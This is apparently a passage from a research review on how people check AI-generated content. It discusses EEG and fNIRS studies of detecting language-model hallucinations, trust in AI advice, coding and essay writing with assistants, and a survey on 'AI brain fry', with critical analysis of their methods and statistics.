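The break and recovery experiments provide little evidence about what a night's sleep restores. Wang and colleagues and Jacquet and colleagues both asked participants to sleep at least seven hours beforehand, and the recovery measurements ended within about an hour of the work. These experiments cannot show whether any after-effect would have lasted until morning, or whether small deficits add up over a week.

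Recovery over whole days is harder to study. Schumann and colleagues explain that researchers can rarely control breaks in a real workplace, and that field studies usually rely on people's own ratings of mood and fatigue. Time of day and practice also affect the results. Performance tends to drop after lunch, so researchers who compared only the hours before and after the lunch break might wrongly conclude that rest does harm.

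The most direct evidence of incomplete recovery comes from the air traffic controllers described earlier, who were already impaired before their shifts, but they had also lost sleep. To find out whether the effects of mental work itself last until the next day, researchers would have to test people on the mornings after hard and easy days, with equal sleep in between.

One biological proposal links daytime work to sleep. When mice wake, potassium outside their brain cells rises and the space between the cells shrinks. Both changes reverse during sleep. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* suggests that long mental work makes the conditions around brain cells harder to maintain and slower to readjust afterwards. The paper reports finding no direct test of this idea during ordinary mental work.

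## Checking AI-written statements while EEG is recorded

An error in a language model's answer, which researchers call a hallucination, is usually as fluent and plausible as any other sentence. The person checking the answer has no gauge or radar echo to watch, and has to compare the answer with a source or their own memory to find the error. A few teams have recorded EEG while people did this or similar work.

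### One trial, from image to key press

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, tested 27 people aged 19 to 30, most of them students. Each trial showed a photograph for 6 seconds, then a cross for 1 second. A sentence about the photograph then appeared one word at a time, with each word shown for 750 milliseconds. This is 80 words a minute, roughly a third of ordinary reading speed. The photograph was no longer on the screen, so people had to check the sentence against their memory of it. After the last word, they pressed one key if the sentence matched the photograph and another if it did not, then pressed the space bar to start the next trial.

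The sentences came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that describes images. The team chose 60 photographs that the model had described with some errors, and took one clearly wrong sentence and one correct sentence from each description. A wrong sentence might mention an object that was not there, give the wrong number or state of an object, or misstate how two objects were related. The team also had GPT-4 check each sentence against general knowledge, so that readers could find an error only by comparing the sentence with the photograph.

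On average, people judged 84.29% of the 120 sentences correctly. Accuracy was 91% for errors about relations, 89% for errors about objects and 86% for errors about attributes such as number, but these differences were not significant. These figures imply that the average person missed about 7 of the 60 wrong sentences and rejected about 12 of the 60 correct ones. If a wrong sentence counts as a signal, the hit rate was about 88% and the false-alarm rate about 20%. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 and a bias (c) of about −0.17, which means people leaned slightly towards reporting an error.

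### Four responses to a wrong word

Zhu and colleagues compared the ERPs to three kinds of word: wrong words in sentences the person rejected (caught errors), wrong words in sentences the person accepted (missed errors), and correct words in sentences the person accepted.

They examined four parts of the response, each named for its direction (N for negative, P for positive) and approximate timing in milliseconds. The N100 reflects early visual processing and tends to grow when people pay more attention. The P200 is usually larger for striking or unexpected items. The N400 grows when a word's meaning does not fit its context. *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies* (1983) reported a large N400 when people reading prose one word at a time came to a word that made no sense.

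Researchers first linked the P600 to grammar. *Distinct patterns of neural modulation* (Kuperberg, Holcomb and colleagues, 2003) found that when people judged whether sentences were plausible, grammatical errors produced a P600 and implausible meanings produced an N400. Later studies found that some errors of meaning also produce a P600, and many researchers interpret it as a sign that the reader is reanalysing the sentence.

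The table shows which of seven regions of the head had significantly larger responses to caught errors, and how consistent the difference was across people (partial eta squared).

| Response | Milliseconds after the word | Caught errors compared with correct words | Largest partial eta squared for that comparison | Caught errors compared with missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100 | 50–120 | Larger in 2 regions | 0.16 | Larger at the back of the head (p = 0.04) |
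| P200 | 120–280 | Larger in 5 regions | 0.41 | Larger in the central and parietal regions (p = 0.009) |
| N400 | 280–550 | Larger in 2 regions | 0.39 | No significant difference (lowest p = 0.057) |
| P600 | 550–750 | Larger in 6 regions | 0.55 | Larger in the parietal region (p = 0.04) |

Caught errors differed most consistently from correct words in the central P600, where the average difference was about 1.1 times its standard deviation across people. Missed errors did not differ significantly from correct words in any region or time window.

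The N100 result is the hardest to explain as error detection. Within 120 milliseconds, a reader has barely begun to recognise a word, let alone compare it with a remembered photograph. The wrong words may also have differed from the correct ones in length or frequency, either of which could affect early responses, and the paper gives no figures for them.

A wrong word was the target in this task, so the P600 may reflect people finding what they were looking for. A response like the P3b in the radar study by Haubert and colleagues could have contributed to it. Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest that people gave more mental resources to words that served the goal of the task.

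Each person wrongly rejected about 12 correct sentences, which could help to settle this, but the team left them out of the comparison. If words in those sentences also produced a large P600, the response would reflect the reader's decision that something was wrong, whether or not it was.

### Whether missed errors escape checking

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the errors people miss do not trigger the brain's usual fact-checking process, and suggest that this is because the model's text is so fluent and coherent. Their data are consistent with the conclusion, but the experiment did not test the explanation. The same model wrote every sentence, including those in which people caught the error, and no group read errors in clumsy or human-written text for comparison.

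People rejected correct sentences more often than they accepted wrong ones, which also gives little support to the idea that fluent text made them more likely to agree. Poor memory of the photograph explains the mistakes more easily, since it leads to errors in both directions.

People could not examine every detail of a photograph in six seconds, and they did not know which detail the sentence would mention. Suppose the photograph showed four cups on a table and the sentence says there were three. A reader who did not count the cups remembers nothing that conflicts with "three", so he or she may check the word as carefully as any other and still find nothing wrong. The brain response would then look like the response to a correct word.

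Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*, found direct evidence that these responses depend on what the reader knows. Twenty-nine people judged whether statements in Spanish were true or false. Some were well known, some were false, and some were true but unfamiliar, such as that a giraffe's tongue is black. N400 was larger for both false and unfamiliar statements than for well-known ones, so it responds to statements the reader does not expect, even true ones. P600 was larger for false statements than for unfamiliar ones, so it came closer to separating what readers knew to be wrong from what they did not know.

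A better version of the photograph experiment would record eye movements to show whether people had looked at the relevant detail. After each sentence, experimenters could also ask people what they remembered, such as how many cups they had seen. If people who remembered four cups still accepted "three" and showed no P600, Zhu and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger. Leaving the photograph on the screen would show how many of the errors came from memory alone.

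The paper also suggests that readers registered missed errors unconsciously, but its N400 results lean towards missed errors resembling correct words. The paper bases its suggestion on the lack of a significant N400 difference between missed and caught errors. Before correction for multiple tests, however, the two differed at p below 0.05 in five of the seven regions. Unconscious detection should also make missed errors differ from correct words, and they did not differ significantly (p = 0.56 in the central region before correction).

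All results for missed errors are imprecise because each person missed only about 7 errors, compared with about 53 caught. This makes random noise in the averaged EEG signal nearly three times as large for missed errors as for caught ones. The most accurate participants made only 8 mistakes of any kind. According to *Are emojis better*, an ERP study of chatbot replies, such experiments need more than 50 repetitions of each condition per person.

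Zhu and colleagues calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, and concluded that missed errors produce no medium or large effect. With 27 people, an ordinary two-sided test needs a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations to have that chance. The standard deviation also includes the noise from averaging so few trials, so any real difference looks smaller when expressed in standard deviations.

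### Predicting errors from the reader's EEG

The team then trained classifiers to recognise errors from the EEG. They reported the results as AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen item of one kind higher than a randomly chosen item of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures below are for people whose data were not used in training, and the ranges cover three types of classifier.

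| Comparison | Single words | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors and correct words | 0.80–0.86 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed errors and correct words | 0.50–0.52 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Caught and missed errors | 0.46–0.54 | 0.47–0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues take the second row as further evidence that missed errors leave no trace in the EEG, but the third row casts doubt on this. If missed errors looked just like correct words, the classifiers should have separated caught errors from missed ones about as easily as from correct words. Instead, they did no better than chance. They probably had too few missed errors to learn from. In the word-level comparison of missed errors with correct words, one classifier identified none of the missed errors, as would happen if it always gave the more common answer.

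A more informative test would be to train a classifier on EEG responses to caught errors and correct words, then apply it to responses to missed errors without retraining. If it scored missed errors like correct words, the EEG response to the error was probably absent. Intermediate scores would suggest a weaker version of the same response.

The paper also reports that EEG distinguished wrong from correct sentences better (AUC 0.93) than four methods (0.85 to 0.89) that use the model's own output, such as its confidence in each word. The EEG method is of limited use, though, because it works only when the reader has already caught the error and could simply press a key. It might still help when people read without judging each sentence, but they may also check less carefully, and the experiment did not test them.

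### An hour of checking without a time-on-task analysis

Zhu and colleagues did not analyse the effect of time on task. The visit took about 90 minutes, including 30 for fitting the equipment and giving instructions. Since the sentences were in random order, comparing the first and last 60 trials would be straightforward. Each half would contain about 26 caught errors per person, enough for a rough estimate of whether the P600 had shrunk. The 3 or 4 missed errors per half would be too few for an ERP analysis, but the team could still compare accuracy.

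Even with that analysis, the task would test endurance only mildly. People chose when to start each trial, so they could rest between sentences. Half the sentences were wrong, which gave people a reason to keep looking for errors. The errors were fairly plain, because a small model made them and the team selected sentences that were clearly wrong. A larger model might make errors that are harder to notice, and someone checking a report would have to judge many connected statements without a pause after each one.

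The words also appeared at a fixed pace, so readers could not skip easy words or return to doubtful ones. The task therefore could not show whether people skim or stop looking back at earlier sentences when they tire, as they might in normal reading.

### Hard decisions and wrong advice

An earlier experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice from an AI system more often when a decision is hard. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in 240 blurred images. For each image, people first had 6 seconds to choose one of four answers without help. They then saw the same image with the AI system's answer and chose again. The system was right 80% of the time. For half the images, a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had influenced its answer.

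The researchers measured mental workload during the first choice, before people saw the advice. They sorted each person's decisions into low and high workload using the theta/alpha ratio, with theta measured at the front of the head and alpha farther back. The sorting matched whether the image was easy or hard 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When workload was high, the odds that people resisted wrong advice were about a tenth of those at low workload (odds ratio 0.10, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). For example, a person who resisted wrong advice 90% of the time at low workload would do so about 48% of the time at high workload. People were no more likely to accept correct advice when workload was high, so they had not simply decided to trust the system. With advice, people at low workload were more accurate than either they or the system had been alone, but at high workload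 they were less accurate than the system alone.

Part of the drop in resistance comes from how Zhang and colleagues counted cases. When a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was wrong in a different way, they counted a switch to the advice as overreliance but left the case out if the person kept the first answer. Such cases could therefore only lower the resistance score, and they occur more often when images are hard.

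The method of counting can lower the score even when a person keeps correct answers just as often. Suppose a person receives ten pieces of wrong advice on easy images, has the right answer each time and keeps it in eight cases. The score is 80%. On ten hard images, the person starts with the right answer five times and keeps it four times, which is also 80%. In the other five cases, the person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the advice three times. Counting these switches lowers the score to 4 out of 8, or 50%. The real drop was larger than the 30 points in this example, so the method of counting may not explain all of it. A separate analysis of cases with a correct first answer would give a clearer result.

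The heatmaps had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the image even when the system is wrong, so it does little to help people spot a mistake. The paper gives identical statistics for the heatmaps' effects on resisting wrong advice and on accepting correct advice, so one set is probably a copying error.

The researchers used EEG mainly to identify which images each person found hard, and did not use it to measure the effort of checking the advice. They reported no analysis of time on task, although the trials alone would have taken nearly 70 minutes. They excluded 11 of the 45 recruits for missing more than ten responses. If some of them had lost concentration, these exclusions removed the participants most relevant to long supervision.

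### Attention and memory as measures of trust

Other teams have used EEG to estimate how much people trust an AI system without asking them. Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) presented two such experiments at a conference, in *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention (N2pc)*. Each half of the brain mainly processes the opposite side of the visual field, so when a person attends to an item on one side, the EEG becomes more negative over the opposite side of the head. Both experiments used the difference between the two sides of the head, called N2pc, which shows how much attention the item received.

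In the first experiment, people searched for a line and reported its orientation. In some trials, a simple algorithm that the researchers described as AI suggested the answer, and people confirmed or overruled it. N2pc was largest when people worked alone, smaller with an unreliable algorithm, and smallest with a reliable one. The researchers concluded that people left more of the search to an algorithm they trusted, but never stopped attending altogether. Wiese and Feldmann-Wüstefeld (2026) published the method in a journal article, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence with the N2pc component*.

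The second experiment used CDA, a similar difference between the two sides of the head that lasts as long as people hold items from one side of a display in memory. People had to remember the items on one side while the algorithm was responsible for the other. CDA would be large if they trusted the algorithm and remembered only their own side, and smaller if they also kept track of the algorithm's side. CDA was smaller when people shared the task than when they worked alone, and smaller still when the algorithm was unreliable. In *Implicit neural measures of trust in artificial intelligence*, CDA fell when the algorithm became less reliable and recovered when its reliability returned.

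Both signals measure where people direct their attention or memory, which can change for reasons other than trust. In a long session, a smaller N2pc might mean that the person trusts the system more, or that boredom or fatigue has made them look less carefully. To tell these apart, researchers would need to include trials without the system throughout the session, since fatigue should reduce N2pc in those trials too.

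*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026), a behavioural study, estimated people's attention from how well they judged which of two events came first. Wrong classifications by a mock AI system reduced people's attentional capacity compared with correct ones, but this did not appear to help them judge the classifications. An AI error may therefore change people's attention without helping them catch it.

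An older approach records the brain response when people see a system make a mistake. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, 21 people watched algorithms do a simple task in which letters indicated which of two answers was correct. Each algorithm was right either 60% or 90% of the time. A positive EEG response after mistakes was larger for the more reliable algorithms and increased with people's ratings of trust. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Reliability did not affect that response, but a later positive response was again larger after mistakes by the more reliable system. In one condition, people with higher trust showed a smaller late response, the reverse of the relationship in the first study.

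The difference in reliability also changed how rare the mistakes were. A system that is right 90% of the time makes one mistake in ten trials, whereas one that is right 60% of the time makes four. Rare events produce larger late EEG responses even when trust is not involved. Researchers could separate the effects of trust and rarity by keeping the number of mistakes the same and changing something else that affects trust, such as how serious the mistakes are. The earlier study told people that either experts or novices had built the algorithm, but this had no effect on the EEG.

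Classifiers have had limited success recognising whether a person trusts a system too much, too little or about the right amount. In *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception* (2025), the classifiers reached macro-F1 scores of 53% to 55%. Macro-F1 averages performance across categories, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

### Who readers think wrote the text

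People may also process an error differently when they believe that an AI system made it. In *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM*, Rao, Wu and Cai gave two groups the same Chinese sentences, telling one group that a language model had written them and the other that people had. Some sentences contained a nonsensical phrase, such as setting the moon instead of the clock. The N400 effect of these phrases was smaller in the first group (0.57 microvolts) than in the second (1.13 microvolts), while the late positive effect was larger in the first group (1.75 microvolts) than in the second (0.94 microvolts).

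Rao and colleagues suggest that readers expect more nonsense from a language model, so nonsense surprises them less, but that they then work harder to make sense of it. Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story*, found a similar reduction in N400. Thirty-eight Czech speakers read two stories written by people, but believed that an AI system had written one of them. Words that did not fit the story produced a smaller N400 in that one.

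The result did not extend to false facts in the experiment by Filimonova and colleagues. Before each statement, an icon showed whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a person. The N400 and P600 to the critical word did not depend on the icon, nor did people's truth ratings. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to fact-checking, because people had to judge whether each statement was true. It also differed in changing the supposed source from trial to trial, which may have given people less time to form expectations, and in using false facts, which are less strange than setting the moon. With 29 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

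## Writing and programming with an AI assistant

People who write or program with an AI assistant write prompts, wait for replies and produce part of the work, unlike the people who judged AI-written sentences or confirmed an algorithm's answers, who did little besides checking. Three teams recorded brain activity while people worked with an assistant and compared it with brain activity during the same work without one.

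### Two programming tasks

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen as they wrote Java programs. Each student did two 20-minute tasks, one with ChatGPT open beside the code editor and one with an ordinary web page in its place. One task was to program how a phone chooses between Wi-Fi and mobile data, and the other was to program a simple online shop. The instructions were mostly diagrams, which were hard to paste into a prompt. The researchers varied the order of the two tasks and whether students had ChatGPT first or second.

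The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. All 60 students wore EEG equipment and sat in front of an eye tracker. Only the 34 in Bari also wore a wristband, because the Copenhagen laboratory could not obtain one. The wristband measured heart rate variability and skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

In the main analysis, only one of ten measures differed significantly with AI use: the theta/alpha ratio was lower when students used the assistant (β = −1.11, corrected p = 0.01). This ratio usually rises with mental workload, so Burelli and colleagues concluded that students were less engaged because they left part of the work to ChatGPT. The result was similar for undergraduates and graduates, although these groups differ much less in experience than novice and professional programmers do.

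The figure of −1.11 is the difference between working with and without AI in the first task only, not the assistant's average effect, because the statistical model uses the first task without AI as its reference point. The other coefficients (−1.03 for the second task and 1.27 for the combination of AI and second task) are needed to calculate the values for the second task.

| Theta/alpha ratio relative to the first task without AI | First task | Second task |
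|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | −1.03 |
| With AI | −1.11 | −0.87 |

The ratio was high when students did their first task without AI, and about equally low in the other three cases. In the second task alone, the ratio did not differ significantly between working with and without AI (β = 0.15, p = 0.79).

Every student worked both with and without AI, but the first-task gap compares different people, since about half started with the assistant and half without. Changes within the same people give weaker support for an effect of AI. The ratio fell by 0.87 among students who started without AI and then received it. It hardly changed (−1.11 to −1.03) among those who started with AI and then lost it, although they now had to write all the code themselves. Averaging the two groups gives an AI effect of about −0.48, less than half the headline figure, and an effect of about −0.40 from doing a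 task second.

### Offloading, practice or fatigue

If a lower ratio means less engagement, students who did their second task unaided were about as disengaged as those using ChatGPT. That is possible, but their ratio may also have been lower because they had become familiar with the editor and the style of the instructions, or had grown tired. Practice should lower the ratio by making the work easier, while fatigue can raise or lower it. Burelli and colleagues reported only the ratio, so readers cannot tell whether theta or alpha changed.

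Offloading could still explain part of the result. The coefficient for how much the AI effect differed between the two tasks (1.27) was not significant either (p = 0.11), so the data don't establish that the effect disappeared in the second task. They are consistent with a modest effect of AI combined with an effect of order, or with chance differences between the students who started with AI and those who started without.

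AI use, task order and their combination together explained only 2% of the variation in the ratio. Stable differences between people explained another 22%. The remaining three-quarters was unexplained variation within people, so a single reading would be very weak evidence of whether someone was using an assistant.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears from the corrected p-value. The researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each type of signal, and EEG had just two measures. Correcting across all ten measures would raise the p-value for the first-task gap to just over 0.05 in the main analysis and to about 0.18 in the analysis of the first task alone.

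The two sites measured "frontal-midline" theta differently. In Bari, it came from two electrodes well to either side of the midline. In Copenhagen, it came from 15 frontal electrodes, including some just above the eyes, where blinks affect the signal most. The team removed blinks and muscle activity with independent component analysis, which splits a recording into separate sources. Because the Bari headset had only eight electrodes, the method could separate at most eight sources there and may have left some blinks and muscle activity in the data.

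The eye tracker showed that students blinked more with AI in the second task (β = 1.76, corrected p below 0.01) but not in the first. People tend to blink less while reading demanding material, so Burelli and colleagues took this as further evidence of reduced engagement. But the ratio differed only in the first task. If both measures tracked engagement well, they should have agreed within the same task.

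Students using an assistant may also blink more because they are waiting for a reply or because they are tired, since blinking usually increases with fatigue. Blink rate was not a preregistered measure, so the result needs confirmation in a new sample.

### What the programming averages include

The main analysis covered each whole task, so it combined reading diagrams, writing prompts, waiting, typing and checking code. Burelli and colleagues cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying an assistant's suggestions. At that rate, students would have spent about four and a half minutes of a 20-minute task checking code. Checking could have been hard during those minutes even if the average for the whole task fell.

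Waiting could also lower the average theta/alpha ratio, because alpha over the back of the head tends to rise when people have little to look at. The team logged students' exchanges with ChatGPT and recorded their screens, so a further analysis could compare the minutes spent reading generated code with those spent waiting or typing.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the assistant helped. No student produced a program that compiled and ran successfully against the prepared tests, and everyone used the full 20 minutes. The researchers therefore dropped two planned measures, tests passed and completion time, and scored how much of each program was correct. They don't report a direct comparison of these scores with and without AI, or whether NASA-TLX ratings were lower with AI, although students completed the questionnaire after both tasks.

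The students used GPT-4o-mini, a small model by 2026 standards. A stronger assistant might have written either program from a short description, leaving students with less to write and more to check. The effect on EEG could then be larger or smaller, depending on how thoroughly they checked the code.

### Essays and "cognitive debt"

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied essay writing over four months. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18, which used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each group worked the same way for three sessions. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and those from the no-tools group used ChatGPT.

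The main EEG measure was connectivity, which estimates how strongly activity at one electrode is statistically linked to activity at another. The analysis was directed, so a link from the front of the head to the back could differ in strength from the link in the opposite direction. Connectivity does not directly measure how hard a brain region is working or how well a person is thinking.

Kosmyna and colleagues reported that brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In the fourth session, participants who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided had reduced alpha and beta connectivity. The researchers called the proposed long-term harm "cognitive debt".

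Unlike mental fatigue, cognitive debt would come from leaving mental work to a machine and could last until the person practised that work again. A fall in brain activity from one session to the next might fit the idea of cognitive debt, but it would not show that using ChatGPT had exhausted anyone.

### The criticisms

The study attracted wide attention, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment. In a detailed critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is stricter than the usual 80%, but 18 people per group is small by either standard.

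Their more serious objection is that the original team apparently ran up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes without explaining how it selected them. If none of the differences were real, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 50 significant results. The team corrected for multiple tests in some cases, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether the correction covered every test.

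Another problem is that a "significant connection" in this study was a link that was significantly stronger in one group than in another, which does not show how strong the link was in either group. Suppose 50 links are slightly stronger in people writing unaided and 10 are much stronger in people using ChatGPT. The count of significant links would be 50 to 10 in favour of the unaided writers, even if the average strength across all the links were the same in both groups.

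The direction of the result was not consistent either. According to Stanković and colleagues, in the beta band the same counting method appears to show more engagement in the ChatGPT group than in the unaided group. The ChatGPT group also had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity may reflect shifts of attention, a different strategy or lower motivation.

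They raise similar doubts about the behavioural results. ChatGPT users were worse at quoting their essays, but people who used a search engine did as well as those who wrote unaided. This does not fit the idea that people do steadily worse as they get more help. People who reported low ownership of their essays could also have been judging accurately, since they had written less of the text.

The fourth session provides the main evidence for a lasting effect, but it is the weakest part of the study. Only a third of the original participants took part, and they wrote on topics they had already seen. No group continued with the same tool, so the researchers could not separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of returning to a familiar topic. The preprint's results and discussion sections also give opposite accounts of which group quoted more accurately in that session.

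Kosmyna and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the critique. In September 2026, *PAUSE*, a paper on a self-reflection tool, still described the study as a preprint. The study's data fit the idea that people think differently when ChatGPT supplies much of an essay, but they don't establish that this causes lasting harm.

### Reading, planning, poems and personal reflection

The assistant's effect may depend on how much of the work it can do. Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* with four kinds of task, ranging from objective to personal. Twenty people aged 18 to 25 answered reading questions from a university entrance test, planned an event, wrote a short poem and explained why they loved an album or film. They did each kind of task once with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word and once without it. Two of the researchers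 worked at Microsoft.

The researchers used fNIRS to measure blood oxygen changes over the left and right prefrontal cortex. They analysed slow oscillations, which take about 14 to 50 seconds per cycle and tend to weaken when the cortex becomes more active. Only 14 people had usable recordings.

Copilot lowered the average NASA-TLX score by 5.5 points for reading, 3.7 for planning and 5.8 for the poem, but only 0.2 for personal reflection. Work quality improved for reading and planning but not for the other two tasks. Copilot did not significantly change prefrontal activity on either side (lowest p = 0.11), and its effect did not differ significantly between tasks. Heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance did not change significantly either.

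The right prefrontal cortex was more active during personal reflection than during reading or planning, with or without Copilot. Russell and colleagues attribute this to remembering personal experiences, and suggest that assistants are less useful when a task depends on such memories. The evidence for the difference in brain activity is weak, because it appeared in only one of two signals, on one side of the head, and barely passed the team's significance threshold (p = 0.024, with a limit of 0.025).

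Copilot may have changed prefrontal activity even though the study detected no effect. Fourteen people are too few to exclude a moderate change, and the researchers suggest that the tasks may have been too easy for fNIRS to register a difference. Still, workload ratings changed without a detectable change in the brain measure, as in the chart-reading experiment by Yim and colleagues.

### Where the studies agree

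| | Burelli and colleagues | Kosmyna and colleagues | Russell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Programming | Essays | Reading, planning, poems, reflection |
| People with brain recordings | 60 | 54, of whom 18 did the fourth session | 14 |
| Who worked with and without AI | The same people | Different groups for three sessions, then a switch | The same people |
| Brain measure | Theta/alpha ratio | Links between EEG electrodes | Slow blood oscillations |
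| Reported result with AI | Lower in the first task only | Weaker overall, but possibly not in beta | No significant change |

The three studies do not consistently show that AI "reduces brain activity". Two reported a lower EEG measure in at least some conditions, but they used different measures and both results have serious weaknesses. The third found no significant change in blood oxygen signals. None found a consistent rise in brain activity with AI, which might have been expected if checking the output had been harder than doing the work unaided.

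All three studies compared producing something alone with producing it alongside an assistant. Supervisors who review a stream of finished code or reports do a different job, which no participant did for hours. A fair comparison for that job would be checking the same amount of human-written work.

### Saved effort or skipped checking

Suppose an assistant gives two programmers the same correct function. The first reads every line before accepting it, and the second pastes it in unread. Their finished programs are identical, and both programmers may show less brain activity than someone writing the function from scratch. The first may do so because reading code can take less effort than writing it, and the second because they skipped the check.

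For the same reason, better results with AI do not show that people checked the output. Copilot could easily answer the reading questions, so people who copied its answers would have scored well. Participants also rated their workload lower with Copilot, but this could have happened either because the tool saved them unnecessary effort or because they didn't read its answers. One participant worried about this, writing that with the tool they would not make the effort to check the answers and would later doubt them.

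Some of the essay writers seem to have skipped work. Chow reported in TIME that by the end of the study ChatGPT users often copied and pasted. Stanković and colleagues report that participants also complained of too little time, so the time limit may have encouraged copying. Difficulty in quoting the essays is weaker evidence of skipped work, because people may read a text carefully and still remember it less well than one they wrote themselves. Burelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues in which handing information over to an external aid improved immediate performance but weakened later memory of it.

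Surveys also suggest that trust can reduce checking. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, cited by Burelli and colleagues, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less effort in critical thinking. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which students who trust AI routinely hand over their thinking, lose practice and then need AI more. Neither academic seniority nor experience with AI automatically led to responsible use. These surveys describe habits, so they cannot show whether a drop in theta or connectivity marks a moment when someone failed to check.

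The programming study gives a more direct hint because it compared physiological measures with code quality. When students had AI, those who blinked more in the middle of a task tended to produce worse code (p = 0.03). If more blinking means less engagement, this fits the idea that they had stopped checking. But without AI, students who blinked more produced better code (p = 0.04), so blinking cannot be a simple measure of engagement. The researchers did not correct these two p-values for multiple tests. They also mention 60 scores in this analysis, although 60 people doing two tasks should have produced 120.

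A lower theta/alpha ratio doesn't necessarily mean that people check an assistant's work less well. In the image-recognition experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, people resisted wrong advice less often when the ratio was high. If a programmer's ratio falls because an assistant has handled the routine work, the programmer might have more capacity left to notice its mistakes. But if the ratio falls because the programmer has stopped reading the assistant's output, they would be less likely to notice mistakes.

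Checking can also take extra effort that improves performance. Burelli and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues in which programmers who knew that a language model had written the code did better but had a higher workload. If an assistant reduces the effort of writing but increases the effort of reviewing, average effort across the whole task could fall or stay the same. That average would not reveal the strain behind reports of exhaustion from overseeing AI.

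To test whether low brain activity reflects saved effort or skipped checking, researchers could give people finished code with a known number of errors and the same amount to review in every condition. Some people would believe that an AI system wrote the code, and others that a colleague did. Researchers would use eye tracking to see whether people read the faulty lines, and would analyze EEG from those moments instead of averaging it over the whole task. If low activity reflects saved effort, people should still read the faulty lines and catch the errors. If it reflects skipped checking, they should miss more errors when activity is low, mostly in lines they barely looked at. A session of two hours or more would also show whether people check thoroughly at first and stop as they tire.

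## How far the findings apply to checking AI output at work

In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about AI and mental strain, and published the results that March in Harvard Business Review as *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

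### What the worker survey can show

A separate 14% figure is the share of AI users who said they had experienced "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the question was whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Someone who had one bad afternoon a year ago and someone who ends every day exhausted would both answer yes. The question also names the cause, so it measures how many people blame AI for their fatigue.

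The percentages for effort and fatigue are hard to interpret if they come from rating scales, because they depend on the number the scale starts at. If people rate effort from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.0 with little oversight and 3.42 with a lot, the increase is 14%. If the same answers are numbered 0 to 4, the averages become 2.0 and 2.42, and the increase is 21%.

A one-time survey cannot show that oversight caused the extra fatigue. People who oversee a lot of AI may simply have more work, and Axios reports that heavy users and high performers were most at risk. Each person also rated their own job and fatigue, so someone having a bad month might rate both higher.

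It is also unclear which part of oversight tires people. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, gives reading and interpreting generated text, which is verification, as an example of high oversight. ITPro describes people directly overseeing AI agents, which may also mean managing several at once. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that 26% of marketing staff had experienced brain fry, compared with 6% of legal staff. Legal work requires careful checking, so these figures give little support to the idea that checking alone is the main cause, although legal staff may use AI less.

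Workers with brain fry reported 39% more major errors. That figure includes only errors people noticed and remembered, so it can't show how many AI mistakes went unnoticed. The Decoder points out that BCG advises companies on AI projects, which is a reason for independent teams to repeat the survey. Bedard fairly described the findings as an "early warning sign" in CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* Workers who reported more oversight also reported more strain, but the survey did not measure brain activity, error detection or time on task.

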